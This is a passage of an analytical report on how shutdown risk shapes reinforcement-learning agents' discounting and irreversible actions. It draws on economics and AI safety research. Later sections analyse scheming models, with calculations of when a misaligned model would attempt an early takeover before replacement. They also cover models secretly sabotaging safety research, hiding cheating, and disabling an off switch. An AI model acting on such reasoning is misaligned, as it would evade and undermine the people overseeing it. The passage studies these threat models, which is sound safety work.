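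Dasgupta and Maskin argue that the temptation to abandon a patient plan at the last moment comes from uncertainty about when a payoff will arrive. A large, late reward is attractive partly because it might come early, and the chance of that shrinks each day it doesn't arrive. Whether or not this is right about people, an unknown shutdown rate alone gives no reason to expect an agent to abandon its plan this way.

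### Agents trained with an unknown hazard

Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, applied Sozou's argument to deep reinforcement learning. In their model, each episode has its own hazard rate, which is drawn at random at the start and hidden from the agent. They proved that shutdown risk is still equivalent to discounting, but with a discount curve determined by the distribution of hazard rates instead of a single γ.

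Standard learning algorithms need a single γ, but the average of γᵗ over all values of γ between 0 and 1 is 1/(1 + t), a hyperbolic curve. Fedus and colleagues therefore trained one network to estimate values for many discount factors at once and took a weighted average of the estimates. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) had already shown that 200 simple learners with different discount factors together discount hyperbolically.

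The first test was Pathworld, in which the agent makes one choice among several paths. Path i is i² steps long and ends in a reward of i, so longer paths have larger rewards but carry more risk. The hidden hazard averaged 0.05. The hyperbolic agent estimated the paths' values with a mean squared error of 0.002, while the best single discount factor in the comparison had an error of 0.566. An agent with γ = 0.975 still picked the best path, so the hyperbolic agent's advantage was that it valued the other paths accurately, which would matter if the best one were closed.

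The advantage also depended on a good guess about the hazard. The error was 0.493 when the agent assumed an average hazard twice the true one, and 0.814, worse than the best single γ, when it assumed half the true one. When the hazards came from a uniform distribution with the same average, the hyperbolic agent was only slightly ahead, with an error of 0.235 against 0.266.

A hyperbolic agent beat Rainbow, a strong standard agent, on 14 of 19 Atari games. Fedus and colleagues then trained a third agent that learned values for many discount factors but acted on only one of them. It did about as well, so the gain seems to have come from learning over several horizons rather than from choosing actions by hyperbolic discounting. This did not surprise them, because Atari games contain little of the hidden risk that the method is meant to handle.

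Pathworld couldn't test updating on survival, because its agent decides only once. Schultheis and colleagues object that the 2019 method uses a policy that cannot change as the agent survives. Their method weights each future reward by the chance of surviving to it from the present moment, so the policy depends on the time. In one simulation, the agent can spend its income for an immediate reward or invest it to earn interest later. It spends at first, then starts to invest once it has survived long enough for its expected hazard to fall. In another, it moves to a small reward nearby, stays there for a while, and then sets out for a larger, more distant one. Schultheis and colleagues call these changes preference reversals, but the agent becomes more patient each time, and the optimal policy includes the change from the start. The agents also began with the right survival curve and a full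 model of the task, so these results show what an agent should do, not what it would learn to do by itself.

*Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (Mandal, Radanović and colleagues, 2023) studies how to learn the survival curve. One example is a website where the length of each visit is unknown in advance. As before, the weight of each step is the chance of reaching it. If the distribution of lengths is unknown, the algorithm estimates it from past episodes and updates the estimate after blocks of episodes that double in size. Mandal and colleagues prove that the average loss per episode, compared with the best policy, shrinks towards zero whether or not the distribution is known at the start. The proof requires a finite average length, which excludes the α = 1 curve. They also warn that planning only for the average length fails when a few episodes are extremely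 long.

Later work has mostly repaired or extended the 2019 method. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) lets the policy depend on time and reports better results than the original, including on Atari. Those games have no hidden shutdown rate, so the scores are weak evidence of how well an agent would cope with one. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes an agent trained to choose a mixture of discount factors as it moved through three grid tasks. The agent earned near-optimal rewards, but in five runs it favoured unsuitable discount factors on the last task. It also had 4,000 episodes to adjust to each task, which is much slower than updating a belief.

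Ali (2023) proposed a more direct approach in *Non-exponential Reward Discounting in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent estimates its hazard with the statistical methods medical researchers use for patient survival, then sets γ to match. *Why wait?* (2026), which compares theories of delayed reward across biology, economics and machine learning, still lists adaptive discounting by learning agents as an open question.

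### A steady risk, a deadline and an announcement

Two agents that expect to run for the same amount of time may have good reason to act differently, because information about shutdown comes in different forms. The table compares four agents with no impatience of their own. At the start, each expects to run for 20 more time units and can take a reward of 6 now or wait 10 time units for a reward of 10. The last two columns show each agent's position 15 time units later, if it is still running and gets the same offer again.

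| What the agent knows | Expected time left at the start | Choice | Expected time left after 15 units | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard of 0.05 | 20 | waits | 20 | waits |
| Deadline at time 20 | 20 | waits | 5 | takes 6 |
| Constant hazard of 0.05, until a surprise announcement at time 15 raises it to 0.2 | 20 | waits | 5 | takes 6 |
| Unknown hazard (α = 2, β₀ = 20) | 20 | takes 6 | 35 | waits |

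An agent's horizon stays the same length under a constant shutdown hazard, but under a shutdown deadline it gets shorter as time passes, by exactly the amount of time that has passed. The agent gives full weight to rewards due before the deadline and none to later ones, which *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) calls "bounded planning".

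The announcement suddenly shortens the horizon. Ali compares such a change to a terminal diagnosis, which can drastically alter a person's plans. The agent now has 5 units left on average, the same as the agent near its deadline, but if this agent survives another 5 units, it will still have 5 left on average. Its earlier choices were not mistakes, because it had no warning. If it had known from the start that the hazard would rise at time 15, its expected time would have been about 13 units instead of 20. At the start, it would still have waited for the reward of 10, since that arrives before the rise.

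The agent with the unknown hazard starts with the same expected lifetime of 20 units but takes the reward of 6. A small chance of a very long life raises its expected lifetime but doesn't improve its chance of surviving the next ten units, which is only 0.44. The effective horizon is a good summary when the hazard is constant and known, but it can mislead when the hazard isn't.

An announcement can also undo what an agent has learned from surviving. The agent with α = 1 and β₀ = 10 has an expected hazard of 0.01 after 90 units. If its operators then credibly announce that the hazard, whatever it was, is now ten times as high, its belief returns to exactly what it was at the start, with an expected hazard of 0.1. It now takes the 6, where a moment earlier it would have waited for the 10. An observer who missed the announcement would think the agent had restarted its curve. If no shutdown follows,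 the agent becomes more patient again, and after ten more units its expected hazard is down to 0.05. If the operators had instead announced a definite rate of 0.1 and the agent had believed them, its expected hazard would stay at 0.1 however long it survived.

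## When does a shorter horizon hasten an irreversible action, and when does it prevent one?

The effects of an irreversible action last for the rest of the agent's run, so the agent has to weigh the immediate effect against all the later ones. A shorter horizon reduces the total weight of the later effects, which makes the action more attractive if they are bad and less attractive if they are good.

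### Quick gains and investments

Consider an agent that manages a company's servers. It can delete the backups, which frees space worth b to the agent now but costs c at every later step, because faults take longer to repair. The discounted total of those costs is c(γ + γ² + γ³ + …), or cγ/(1 − γ), so deleting the backups is worthwhile if

b > cγ/(1 − γ).

The same agent can spend time building a tool that speeds up its work. This costs K now and gains g at every later step, so it is worthwhile if

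gγ/(1 − γ) > K.

Both actions are irreversible, since the agent cannot restore the backups or recover the time spent building the tool. The factor γ/(1 − γ) in both rules is the effective horizon minus the current step. It shrinks as γ falls, so the agent has more reason to delete the backups and less reason to build the tool.

The table shows the size of the effect for an agent with β = 0.99, when b and K are both 10 and c and g are both 1.

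| Hazard rate h | Discount factor γ | γ/(1 − γ) | Value of deleting the backups | Value of building the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 99 | −89 | 89 |
| 0.01 | 0.980 | 49.3 | −39.3 | 39.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.891 | 8.2 | 1.8 | −1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.495 | 1.0 | 9.0 | −9.0 |

Both values change sign at γ = 10/11, which this agent reaches at a hazard rate of about 8 per cent. At lower hazard rates the agent builds the tool and keeps the backups, while at higher rates it deletes the backups and does not build the tool.

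A long scheme to gain power would resemble the tool, because the effort and the risk of discovery come first and the benefits later. Careless damage resembles deleting the backups. The same rise in the hazard can therefore make an agent less likely to scheme and more likely to break things. (The formulas count gains and costs only while the agent runs, so they don't cover a goal that reaches beyond its shutdown.)

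### Now, never or at the last moment

The threshold rule for quick gains also settles when the agent should act. Suppose it puts off deleting the backups by one step. It then avoids a cost of c at the next step, which is worth γc today, and it collects b one step later, which is worth γb today. Deleting them now is better than deleting them one step later if

b > γc + γb,

and this rearranges into b > cγ/(1 − γ), the same rule as before.

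Under a constant hazard, the choice between deleting the backups now and waiting one step has the same answer at every step. If deleting is better, the agent deletes them immediately. If waiting is better, the agent keeps waiting and never deletes them.

In the Last Moment problem, an agent that jumps gets a reward of 1, then loses 1 at every later step, so b = c = 1 and the threshold is γ = 1/2. Under a constant hazard, the agent jumps at once if γ is below 1/2 and otherwise never jumps. With a hazard of 0.1 and no impatience, γ is 0.9 and the agent expects to run for ten steps, including the current one. Jumping at once has an expected value of 1 − 9 = −8, so the agent never jumps.

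The time-aware agent with a ten-step deadline has the same expected lifetime, but it waits until the last step to take the irreversible jump.

A deadline affects the timing of investments in the opposite way. A patient agent that loses 10 by building the tool and then gains 1 per step will build it at the start if more than ten steps remain after the current one. As the deadline approaches, building the tool stops being worthwhile. A known deadline therefore moves investments to the beginning of a run and quick gains to the end.

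A false alarm about shutdown can do lasting damage by prompting an agent to take a quick gain, but it usually only delays an investment. At a hazard of 0.05, a patient agent expects 19 later steps, so it will not delete the backups for a gain of 10. If its operators unexpectedly announce mid-run that the hazard is now 0.2 for good, the agent expects only 4 later steps and deletes the backups at once. If the operators withdraw the announcement one step later, the agent again expects 19 later steps, but it no longer has backups. By contrast, an agent that put off building the tool because of the announcement can still build it afterwards.

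The agent might avoid this mistake if it knew that the announcement could be withdrawn. Suppose it thinks the operators are equally likely to withdraw the announcement at the next step or let it stand for good. The expected number of later steps is then 0.8 × (1 + 0.5 × 19 + 0.5 × 4) = 10, so deleting the backups now is worth 10 − 10 = 0. If the agent waits a step, it has a 0.8 chance of surviving and, if it survives, a 0.5 chance of finding that the announcement stands. Deleting the backups would then be worth 10 − 4 = 6. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 6 = 2.4, because the agent can then delete the backups only if the announcement stands.

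### The option value of waiting

Economists worked out this reason for delay in the 1970s while studying dams, mines and other projects that destroy natural areas. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, concluded that planners should, in some important cases, restrict activities whose environmental costs are uncertain. Claude Henry published a similar argument in the same year. The simplest version of the argument is a two-period model in Fisher (1997), *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*.

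A planner can develop a piece of land in the first period, develop it in the second, or leave it wild. Development is permanent. The numbers here are invented. Development in the first period brings an immediate benefit of 2, while wild land brings nothing in that period. In the second period, developed land is worth 7, and wild land is worth either 0 or 12 with equal probability. The planner learns which when the second period begins.

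1. If the planner develops at once, the total is 2 + 7 = 9.
2. If the planner waits but ignores the chance to learn, wild land counts at its average value of 6. The best plan is then to develop in the second period, for a total of 7. Developing at once looks better.
3. If the planner waits and uses what it learns, it develops the land when wild land turns out to be worth 0, and leaves it alone when it turns out to be worth 12. The average is (7 + 12)/2 = 9.5, so waiting is better.

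The chance to learn raises the value of waiting from 7 to 9.5. In general, write W for the value of wild land in the second period, D for the value of developed land, and E for an average over what might happen. The increase is

E[max(W, D)] − max(E[W], E[D]),

which is never negative, because a planner who learns something can always ignore it. Environmental economists call this quantity the quasi-option value. It does not require the planner to dislike risk, since the calculation uses only averages. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, nevertheless replaced uncertain benefits with their averages and so left it out.

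The OECD gives three conditions for a quasi-option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. If the planner could return developed land to its wild state at no cost, it could develop now and correct the mistake later. If no new information were coming, the planner would lose the benefit of 2 by waiting and then face the same choice in the second period.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a closely related idea for business investment in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). In an example of theirs that Fisher sets out, a firm can pay for a factory that will make one widget a year for ever. Next year the price of widgets will go up or down and then stay there. Suppose the factory costs 1,000, the price is 100 now and will be either 150 or 50 with equal probability, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. Investing now brings 100 this year and an average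 of 100 in every later year, worth 1,100 in total, for a profit of 100. If the firm waits a year, it can see the new price and build only if it has gone up, for a profit of 650. Because the chance of that is one half, waiting has an expected profit of 325, worth about 295 today. The firm should therefore wait, since 295 is more than the 100 it expects from investing now.

Fisher argues that the environmental and business versions of option value are equivalent. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates them: the quasi-option value is the value of learning if the planner preserves the land, while Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the net value of preserving it. In the land example, learning adds 2.5 to the value of waiting, raising it to 9.5, but developing at once is worth 9, so the right to postpone the decision adds only 0.5. Fisher's proof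 cancels terms that match only if the planner would wait in the first period even without learning. Traeger's distinction therefore seems right, and an agent deciding whether to act now should use the net value.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) makes the same comparison for a firm, which should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it would cost more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. A risk of shutdown changes both amounts. Waiting becomes riskier because the agent may be shut down before it can use what it learns, but a mistake would also do harm for less time.

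### A model in which the agent waits, acts or does nothing

The following model, invented for this report, combines these effects. The agent has no impatience of its own (β = 1), so its discount factor is the survival probability s. It can take an irreversible action that gives an immediate reward of −0.1. From the next step onwards, for as long as the agent runs, the action yields either +1 every step (with probability 0.9) or −1 every step (with probability 0.1). If the agent waits one step before acting, it learns which it would get.

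If it acts now, it gets an average of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per step over an average of s/(1 − s) later steps. The value of acting now is therefore

0.8s/(1 − s) − 0.1.

To benefit from waiting, the agent must survive one step, with probability s, and learn that the result will be good, with probability 0.9. It can then act and collect +1 per step. The value of waiting is

0.9s(s/(1 − s) − 0.1)

if this is positive. Otherwise the agent will not act even after good news, and waiting is worth nothing.

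| Survival probability s | Value of acting now | Value of waiting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 79.10 | 88.12 | wait |
| 0.95 | 15.10 | 16.16 | wait |
| 0.9 | 7.10 | 7.21 | wait |
| 0.8 | 3.10 | 2.81 | act now |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.41 | act now |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.03 | act now |
| 0.05 | −0.06 | 0 | do nothing |

As the horizon gets shorter, the agent first acts sooner and then stops acting at all. When the survival probability s is 0.95, it waits and avoids the bad result. At s = 0.5, it acts at once and accepts a 10 per cent chance of losing 1 at every later step, which it could have avoided by waiting one step. At s = 0.05, it does nothing, because it will probably be shut down before the action's later gains make up for its initial loss.

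The agent waits when s is above about 0.886, acts immediately when s is between about 0.114 and 0.886, and does nothing when s is below 1/11, or about 0.091. It also waits when s is between about 0.091 and 0.114, because the action is then worthwhile only after good news. It gains at most about 0.003 in this narrow band, so the band has little practical importance.

Why does a long horizon favour waiting? If the result is going to be bad, waiting saves the agent the cost of 0.1 and a loss of 1 at every later step. On average this saving is

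0.1 × (s/(1 − s) + 0.1),

which comes to 1.91 at s = 0.95 and 0.11 at s = 0.5. If the result is going to be good, waiting has a cost, because the agent may be shut down before it acts and otherwise starts to collect a step late. On average this costs

0.9 × (1 − s) × (s/(1 − s) − 0.1),

or 0.85 at s = 0.95 and 0.41 at s = 0.5. As s approaches 1, the saving grows without limit, while the cost of waiting one step never exceeds 0.9.

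In this model, the agent acts too early only if the hazard is above 11 per cent per step. The threshold is this high because the agent learns everything in a single step. If it needed n steps to learn the result, the value of waiting would contain sⁿ instead of s, and the agent would wait only if it had at least roughly an 8/9 chance of surviving until the answer arrived. That fraction is the average yield per step from acting blindly, 0.8, divided by the average yield from acting only after good news, 0.9. An agent with s = 0.95 would wait two steps for the answer, but not three. One with s = 0.99 would wait eleven steps, but not twelve, so a hazard of 1 per cent per step is enough to cause premature action if the agent learns slowly.

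Two changes to the model remove most of the danger. In the first, the agent can undo the action without penalty once it sees the result. At s = 0.95, acting at once is then worth about 16.9, more than waiting. The agent still acts early, but a bad result lasts only one step.

In the other model, the bad result yields 0 per step instead of −1. Waiting can then save the agent only the initial loss of 0.1, so even a very patient agent acts at once, and a shorter horizon can't make it act sooner. The widget factory is similar, because even at the low price the firm can't lose more than it spent on the factory. At an interest rate of 1 per cent, the firm invests at once, since the factory makes a profit even at the low price. At 10 per cent it waits, and at 25 per cent it never invests. A shorter horizon only delays or prevents this investment. It can hasten an action only if a mistake goes on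 causing losses that a patient agent would take into account, as in the model with the −1.

### Owners who may lose their property

Owners of oil fields and forests face a similar choice when a government may seize their property or a fire may destroy it. *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources* (Bohn and Deacon, 1997) gives the owner a discount factor of (1 − π)/(1 + r), where r is the interest rate and π is the probability of losing the property before the next period. This is equivalent to γ = β(1 − h). With an interest rate of 5 per cent and a 10 per cent risk of seizure, the factor is about 0.86. A barrel of oil is then worth leaving in the ground for a year only if the profit from selling it will rise by at least about 17 per cent.

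Owners who risk losing their oil to nationalisation may extract it quickly. Laurent-Lucchetti and Santugini (2012), in *Ownership risk and the use of common-pool natural resources*, call this the conventional wisdom and trace it to Ngo Van Long's 1975 analysis, but they describe the evidence as mixed. According to Konrad (1994), in *Resource Extraction and the Threat of Possible Expropriation*, Long's result depends critically on whether the owner has a relatively safe place to invest the proceeds, such as a Swiss bank account. If the government could seize the money as easily as the oil, selling early would offer no protection.

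Shutdown never takes away rewards that the usual reinforcement-learning agent has already collected, so collecting early is safe. An agent whose reward depended on what it still held at shutdown would have less reason to hurry.

Forestry has had its own version of the result since 1984. If fires occur at a constant rate and destroy every tree in a stand, the risk has the same effect as a higher discount rate. Leaving aside the land's value for a later crop, suppose the owner could earn 3 per cent interest on the money from felling. Without fires, the owner should let the trees stand until their value grows by less than 3 per cent a year. With a 2 per cent risk of fire each year, their value must grow by about 5 per cent a year for them to be worth keeping. Since older trees grow more slowly, the owner fells them sooner.

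Felling trees brings in money quickly, while planting them costs money now and yields timber only decades later. Bohn and Deacon therefore expect owners who might lose their land to cut trees younger and replant less land. Both effects reduce the number of trees. With oil, the two effects oppose each other, because the risk of losing the land gives an owner a reason to extract sooner but also makes them less willing to pay for the wells, pumps and pipelines they need before they have anything to sell.

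To test this, Bohn and Deacon first measured how secure ownership was in each country. Using 3,225 observations, each for one country in one year, they estimated how investment's share of national output varied with the type of government and with events such as revolutions, purges and political assassinations, controlling for income, schooling and trade. Other things being equal, that share was 8.5 percentage points higher in parliamentary democracies than in monarchies. They used the part of the estimated share that came from the political variables as an index of ownership security, then compared the index with the use of forests and oil.

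| Outcome | Number of observations | Difference associated with a rise of one standard deviation in security |
|---|---|---|
| Change in forest area, 1980–1985 | 71 | about 2.3 percentage points more favourable |
| Oil wells drilled per year | 643 | 46 per cent |
| Oil output relative to known reserves | 687 | 25 per cent |

Countries with less secure ownership lost more forest, as expected, and the difference was about half the average change over the five years. But they drilled fewer wells and extracted a smaller share of their known oil each year. Bohn and Deacon conclude that the risk of losing equipment discouraged investment enough to outweigh the incentive to extract quickly. The abstract of the published version (Deacon and Bohn 2000) also reports that ownership risk slows resource use in some circumstances.

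In their model, the effect also changes over time. When the risk rises, the pumps are already in place, so owners should extract faster at first. Later, extraction should slow as equipment wears out and they don't replace it. Separate estimates for 25 countries offer some support. Ownership security made a significant difference in seven. In four of those, extraction was faster when ownership was more secure, but in Iran, Iraq and Oman it was faster when ownership was less secure. In those three countries, security was low and changed a lot, so short-term reactions may have dominated.

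These findings make it plausible that risk can slow extraction, but they don't establish how large the effect is. The index differs much more between countries than within one country over time, and its effects on drilling and output lost statistical significance when Bohn and Deacon allowed for fixed differences between countries. Some other feature of insecure countries could therefore explain part of the pattern. The forest result comes from a single five-year period, and the estimated effect halved and became statistically insignificant under a method less sensitive to extreme cases.

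A small example shows how both reactions can come from the same owner. Suppose a well costs 1 to drill, brings in 3 a year later, and from the second year on costs its owner 0.5 a year because of damage to the surrounding land. The value of drilling is

−1 + 3γ − 0.5γ²/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.9, the net value of drilling is −2.35, because the lasting damage outweighs the gain from the oil. At γ = 0.6 it is 0.35, and the owner drills. At γ = 0.3 it is −0.16, because the oil comes too late to repay the cost of the well. The owner drills only if γ is between about 0.37 and 0.77.

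Now suppose somebody has already paid for the well, and everything else is the same. Using it is then worthwhile at any γ below about 0.86. At γ = 0.3, an owner with a well will use it and damage the land, while an owner without one will leave the land alone. Similarly, if the agent that manages the servers already has permission to delete the backups, a higher hazard gives it more reason to do so. If it would first have to spend many steps obtaining that permission, a high enough hazard makes the attempt pointless.

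## Does it matter whether the agent's goal ends when the agent does?

In the models so far, an agent that is shut down loses both the reward it would still have collected and its chance to act. With some goals, it loses only the chance to act. Suppose an agent's goal is for a town to have a flood wall. If its operators shut it down before it builds the wall, it can no longer build one, but shutting it down afterwards doesn't set back the goal, because the wall still stands.

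The survival probability s therefore applies over a different number of steps. Suppose something good happens k steps from now, and the agent's last contribution to it comes at step j. In standard reinforcement learning, the agent must still be running at step k to collect the reward, so the reward's weight is βᵏsᵏ, where β is the agent's pure time preference. An agent with a goal about the world has to survive only until step j, so the weight is βᵏsʲ. If it can do its part immediately, j is 0 and the risk of shutdown does not affect the weight.

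*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) uses the standard discount weights for an advanced AI that people might shut down. With β = 0.99, a 1 per cent risk of shutdown per step again roughly halves the AI's expected total reward. All of the lost reward is for steps after the AI would have been shut down. An agent that wanted a flood wall would lose nothing from the same risk once it had finished the wall.

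A lasting goal also changes the decision about the server backups, which the earlier agent deleted once shutdown was likely enough. Suppose the agent's goal is instead that the company's servers work well, whether or not it is still running. With β = 0.99, deleting the backups still gains 10 at once and loses 1 at every later step, but the losses after shutdown now count too. The net value is −89 at every hazard rate, so the agent keeps the backups even if it expects shutdown at the next step. A deadline would also no longer give it a reason to jump at the last moment, since the trap would keep reducing the value by 1 per step after the deadline.

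So a lasting goal can make an agent more careful about damage it can foresee, but it has a different effect when the agent doesn't yet know whether an action will do good or harm.

### Waiting for an answer that may come too late

The earlier model of waiting needs only one change. The cost (0.1), the chance of a good result (0.9) and the one-step wait for an answer stay the same, but the result is now worth +19 or −19 in total, whether or not the agent is running. (An agent with s = 0.95 has 19 later steps on average, so the two models agree at that value.)

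Acting now is worth

0.9 × 19 − 0.1 × 19 − 0.1 = 15.1.

The survival probability doesn't appear, because the agent's part is over at once. To benefit from waiting, the agent must survive one step and learn that the result will be good, so waiting is worth

s × 0.9 × (19 − 0.1) = 17.01s.

| Survival probability s | Best choice if reward stops at shutdown | Acting now if the result persists | Waiting if the result persists | Best choice if the result persists |
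|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | wait | 15.1 | 16.84 | wait |
| 0.95 | wait | 15.1 | 16.16 | wait |
| 0.9 | wait | 15.1 | 15.31 | wait |
| 0.8 | act now | 15.1 | 13.61 | act now |
| 0.5 | act now | 15.1 | 8.51 | act now |
| 0.05 | do nothing | 15.1 | 0.85 | act now |

The agent with the lasting goal waits when s is above about 0.89, almost the same threshold as before, and acts at once at every lower value. There is no longer a range in which it does nothing. At s = 0.05, the agent has a stronger reason to hurry than at any higher value, because if it waited it would almost certainly lose its only chance to act. Acting at once still carries a 10 per cent risk of a bad result, but the harm now outlasts the agent.

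Being able to undo the action also gives less protection than it did before. If only the agent can undo it, the agent has to survive until it sees the result. At s = 0.5, half of the bad results would remain because the agent had stopped before it could reverse them.

Expected shutdown still discourages long plans that the agent must finish by itself. At a hazard of 0.1 per step, the agent has only about a 12 per cent chance of surviving a 20-step project, and an unfinished project, such as a half-built flood wall, may be worth nothing. Such an agent should prefer work that it can complete quickly or that others will carry on.

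### Which kind of goal does training produce?

A trained agent could have goals for the world after shutdown, even though the discounted sum contains nothing about that world. The sum describes how the training algorithm scores behaviour, and a large neural network could earn a high score for many reasons. Training can also reward results that come after the agent's last action. For example, a coding model may hand in a program and stop, and the tests that determine its reward run afterwards.

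*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether advanced models will develop beyond-episode goals. Carlsmith defines an episode as the period over which training directly pushes a model to care about results. If training ran from 1 January to 1 July 2023, the episode could last at most six months, because no later consequence could have influenced an update. It could also be much shorter.

The period an agent's goal covers need not match what the developers call an episode. Carlsmith cites an experiment by Krueger and colleagues (2020) in which an agent could take a reward of 1 each day or give a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. The researchers treated each day as a separate episode, and the learning algorithm was supposed to ignore rewards on later days. With some settings, Q-learning still produced agents that gave the reward away almost 90 per cent of the time.

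A model's goals might reach beyond even the period that training covers, partly because goals don't have time limits unless something adds them. If a model learns to solve maths problems in five minutes, its goal may simply be that the problem gets solved, with no five-minute limit. A model may also have no clear sense of calendar time during training. It might measure time in words or simulated steps, and a limit in those units could correspond to almost any length of time once it works in the real world. Developers also want models that can run long projects, such as earning money for a company over a year, and Carlsmith thinks that training for such work makes still longer goals more likely.

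However, training doesn't directly encourage these goals, and it penalises them whenever they reduce reward. If the maths model spent its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century, it would get a low score. Developers can deliberately set up such trade-offs and train against the wrong choice. This works less well once a model understands that it is in training, because it might then make the right choice to stop training from changing its goal.

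Carlsmith calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. His gut estimate is a chance of about 25 per cent that a model trained with standard methods would be a schemer, if it is goal-directed, understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than humans. Since scheming requires a goal that extends beyond the training episode, his probability for such goals should be at least as high.

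A goal can extend beyond the episode and still end with the agent. For instance, a model might care about solving a problem itself, so a solution that somebody else found after its shutdown would be worth nothing to it. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, a more recent essay, discusses another important case. It considers only models that value reward for its own sake, and asks whether they would seek it just for the current episode or for every copy that shares their weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. The second sort of model would lose very little when one conversation ended. But if its developers retired every copy, its reward would stop, as in the standard model with a much longer life.

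The essay suggests that a model could come to count rewards to other copies as its own, because the text it learns from usually refers to an AI by a single name, as if all its copies were one individual. Training could correct this if episodes affected one another. For example, developers may ask a model in a separate episode whether it cheated in the previous one. A model that cared about all its copies might hide the cheating so that later copies could repeat it, and would lose reward for the false denial. Current training seems to contain few such interactions, though they will probably become more common as models work in groups more often, according to the essay.

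For near-future models that seek reward, the essay tentatively gives a 55 per cent chance that they seek it only within the episode. It gives 25 per cent to models that seek reward beyond the episode and protect this goal during training, and 20 per cent to models that seek it without protecting the goal. These figures don't cover goals such as the flood wall. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* presents reward-seeking as a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and requires no extra reasoning about how to achieve something else. That counts somewhat against lasting goals but doesn't rule them out.

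Behaviour in training may not show whether an agent's goal ends when the agent does. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a model could do well in reinforcement learning because it wants reward, because it has learned habits suited to different situations, or because it has an almost arbitrary long-term goal. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that motives that produce the same behaviour in training can have radically different results in use. The two models of waiting suggest that a difference might show when shutdown is almost certain. In that case one agent acts and the other does nothing, although both wait when their survival is nearly certain and act when it is moderately likely.

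### Acting before a successor arrives

Developers replace AI models every few months, so a model with a lasting goal might expect to lose its ability to act soon. If its developers didn't intend that goal, the model is misaligned, and its successor may have different goals. Several writers have asked whether such a model would have to act early or not at all.

The forum post *A “weak” AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover*, written when GPT-5 was still hypothetical, considers a model that expects further training to change its goals and competing models to appear. The post argues that if the model thinks no later AI would bring about anything it values, even a poor chance of seizing control could be better than waiting. *Can the AI afford to wait?* describes the same choice as a balance between how fast the model's chance of success grows as it becomes more capable and how fast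 its goal may decay as training alters it.

Suppose an attempt now has a 1 per cent chance of success. A later attempt would have a 20 per cent chance, but the model has only a 2 per cent chance of still being in use, with the same goal, by then. Waiting therefore gives it a 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.4 per cent chance of success, so it should act now if failure has no downside for it. This is the model of waiting again, with a very low s.

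But the AI may well lose something if it fails. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that an attempt is rational only if the AI sees some realistic chance of success, and Carlsmith compares the situation to a prison, where security affects whether anybody bothers to plan an escape. A model that also values something it can get now, such as satisfying its curiosity or finishing its present task, would have to risk that for a remote prospect. A model whose goal always benefits from more resources might still accept the gamble, because it would gain so much by succeeding. A reader of *Can the AI afford to wait?* also doubted that early systems would reason well enough about waiting for the calculation to predict their behaviour. Some might act too early and others wait too long.

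Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) considers misaligned models with at most about a 1 per cent chance of eventually gaining significant control of the future. It predicts that more capable successors will make these models obsolete, but it doesn't conclude that the earlier models would attempt a takeover. The model in its opening story never finds an opportunity worth the risk of discovery. It mostly does its assigned work but occasionally sabotages safety research, which makes things easier for a later model. A model that expects to be replaced could therefore take small, hidden actions with lasting effects, and developers who watched only for an open takeover attempt would miss them.

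Helping a successor makes sense only if the successor will serve the earlier model's goal. Carlsmith expects models from similar training to have goals much closer to one another's than to a human's. In the numerical example, suppose the successor has a 20 per cent chance of success, and the present model values that success a tenth as much as its own. Suppose also that a failed attempt now would alert the developers and ruin the successor's chances. Waiting then gains another 0.98 × 0.2 × 0.1, or about 2 percentage points, and becomes the better choice. The post about the "weak" AGI treats this incentive to wait as bad news, because a failed early attempt would at least have warned people.

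Redwood Research is less sure that a successor would help. If many different goals are compatible with good performance in training, two models may well end up with different ones, and developers could make this more likely by changing the training data between versions. A model that cares about its own future gains nothing from a successor that cares only about the successor's future. The earlier model might try to pass on its goal by influencing the successor's training, but it would have to do so in secret, and its developers had already failed at a similar task while working openly. It might also hope that the successor would reward it for helping, but the two can't agree on terms in advance.

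The argument fails if the model has no goal beyond its current episode. Such a model loses nothing when its developers withdraw it, so it has no reason to prevent its replacement. It could still do damage to get a reward now, as with the quick gains in the earlier examples.

A model with a lasting goal still has other options when it expects to be shut down soon. A reader of *Can the AI afford to wait?* suggests that it could bargain with people or argue openly for its values, since its writings may influence people after its developers delete it. Redwood Research proposes that developers offer such models a deal in which the model reveals its misalignment and stops its sabotage in return for money that a foundation would spend on its behalf. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people could check that the model had kept its promises, possibly long after its retirement. An agent whose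 reward stops at shutdown would have no use for a payment that late, but an agent with a lasting goal might value it more than a 1 per cent chance of success.

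## What changes when the agent can affect its own chance of shutdown?

A single discount factor can represent the risk of shutdown only if the agent's actions don't change that risk. But a delivery robot can drive fast or slowly, a trading program can stake a little or a lot, and a program with the right access could disable its own off switch. Each choice brings some reward now and also changes the chance that the agent will still be running to collect the next one.

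The survival probability therefore has to depend on what the agent does. Write s(x, a) for the chance that an agent that takes action a in state x is still running at the next step. The value of that action is

reward now + β × s(x, a) × average value next.

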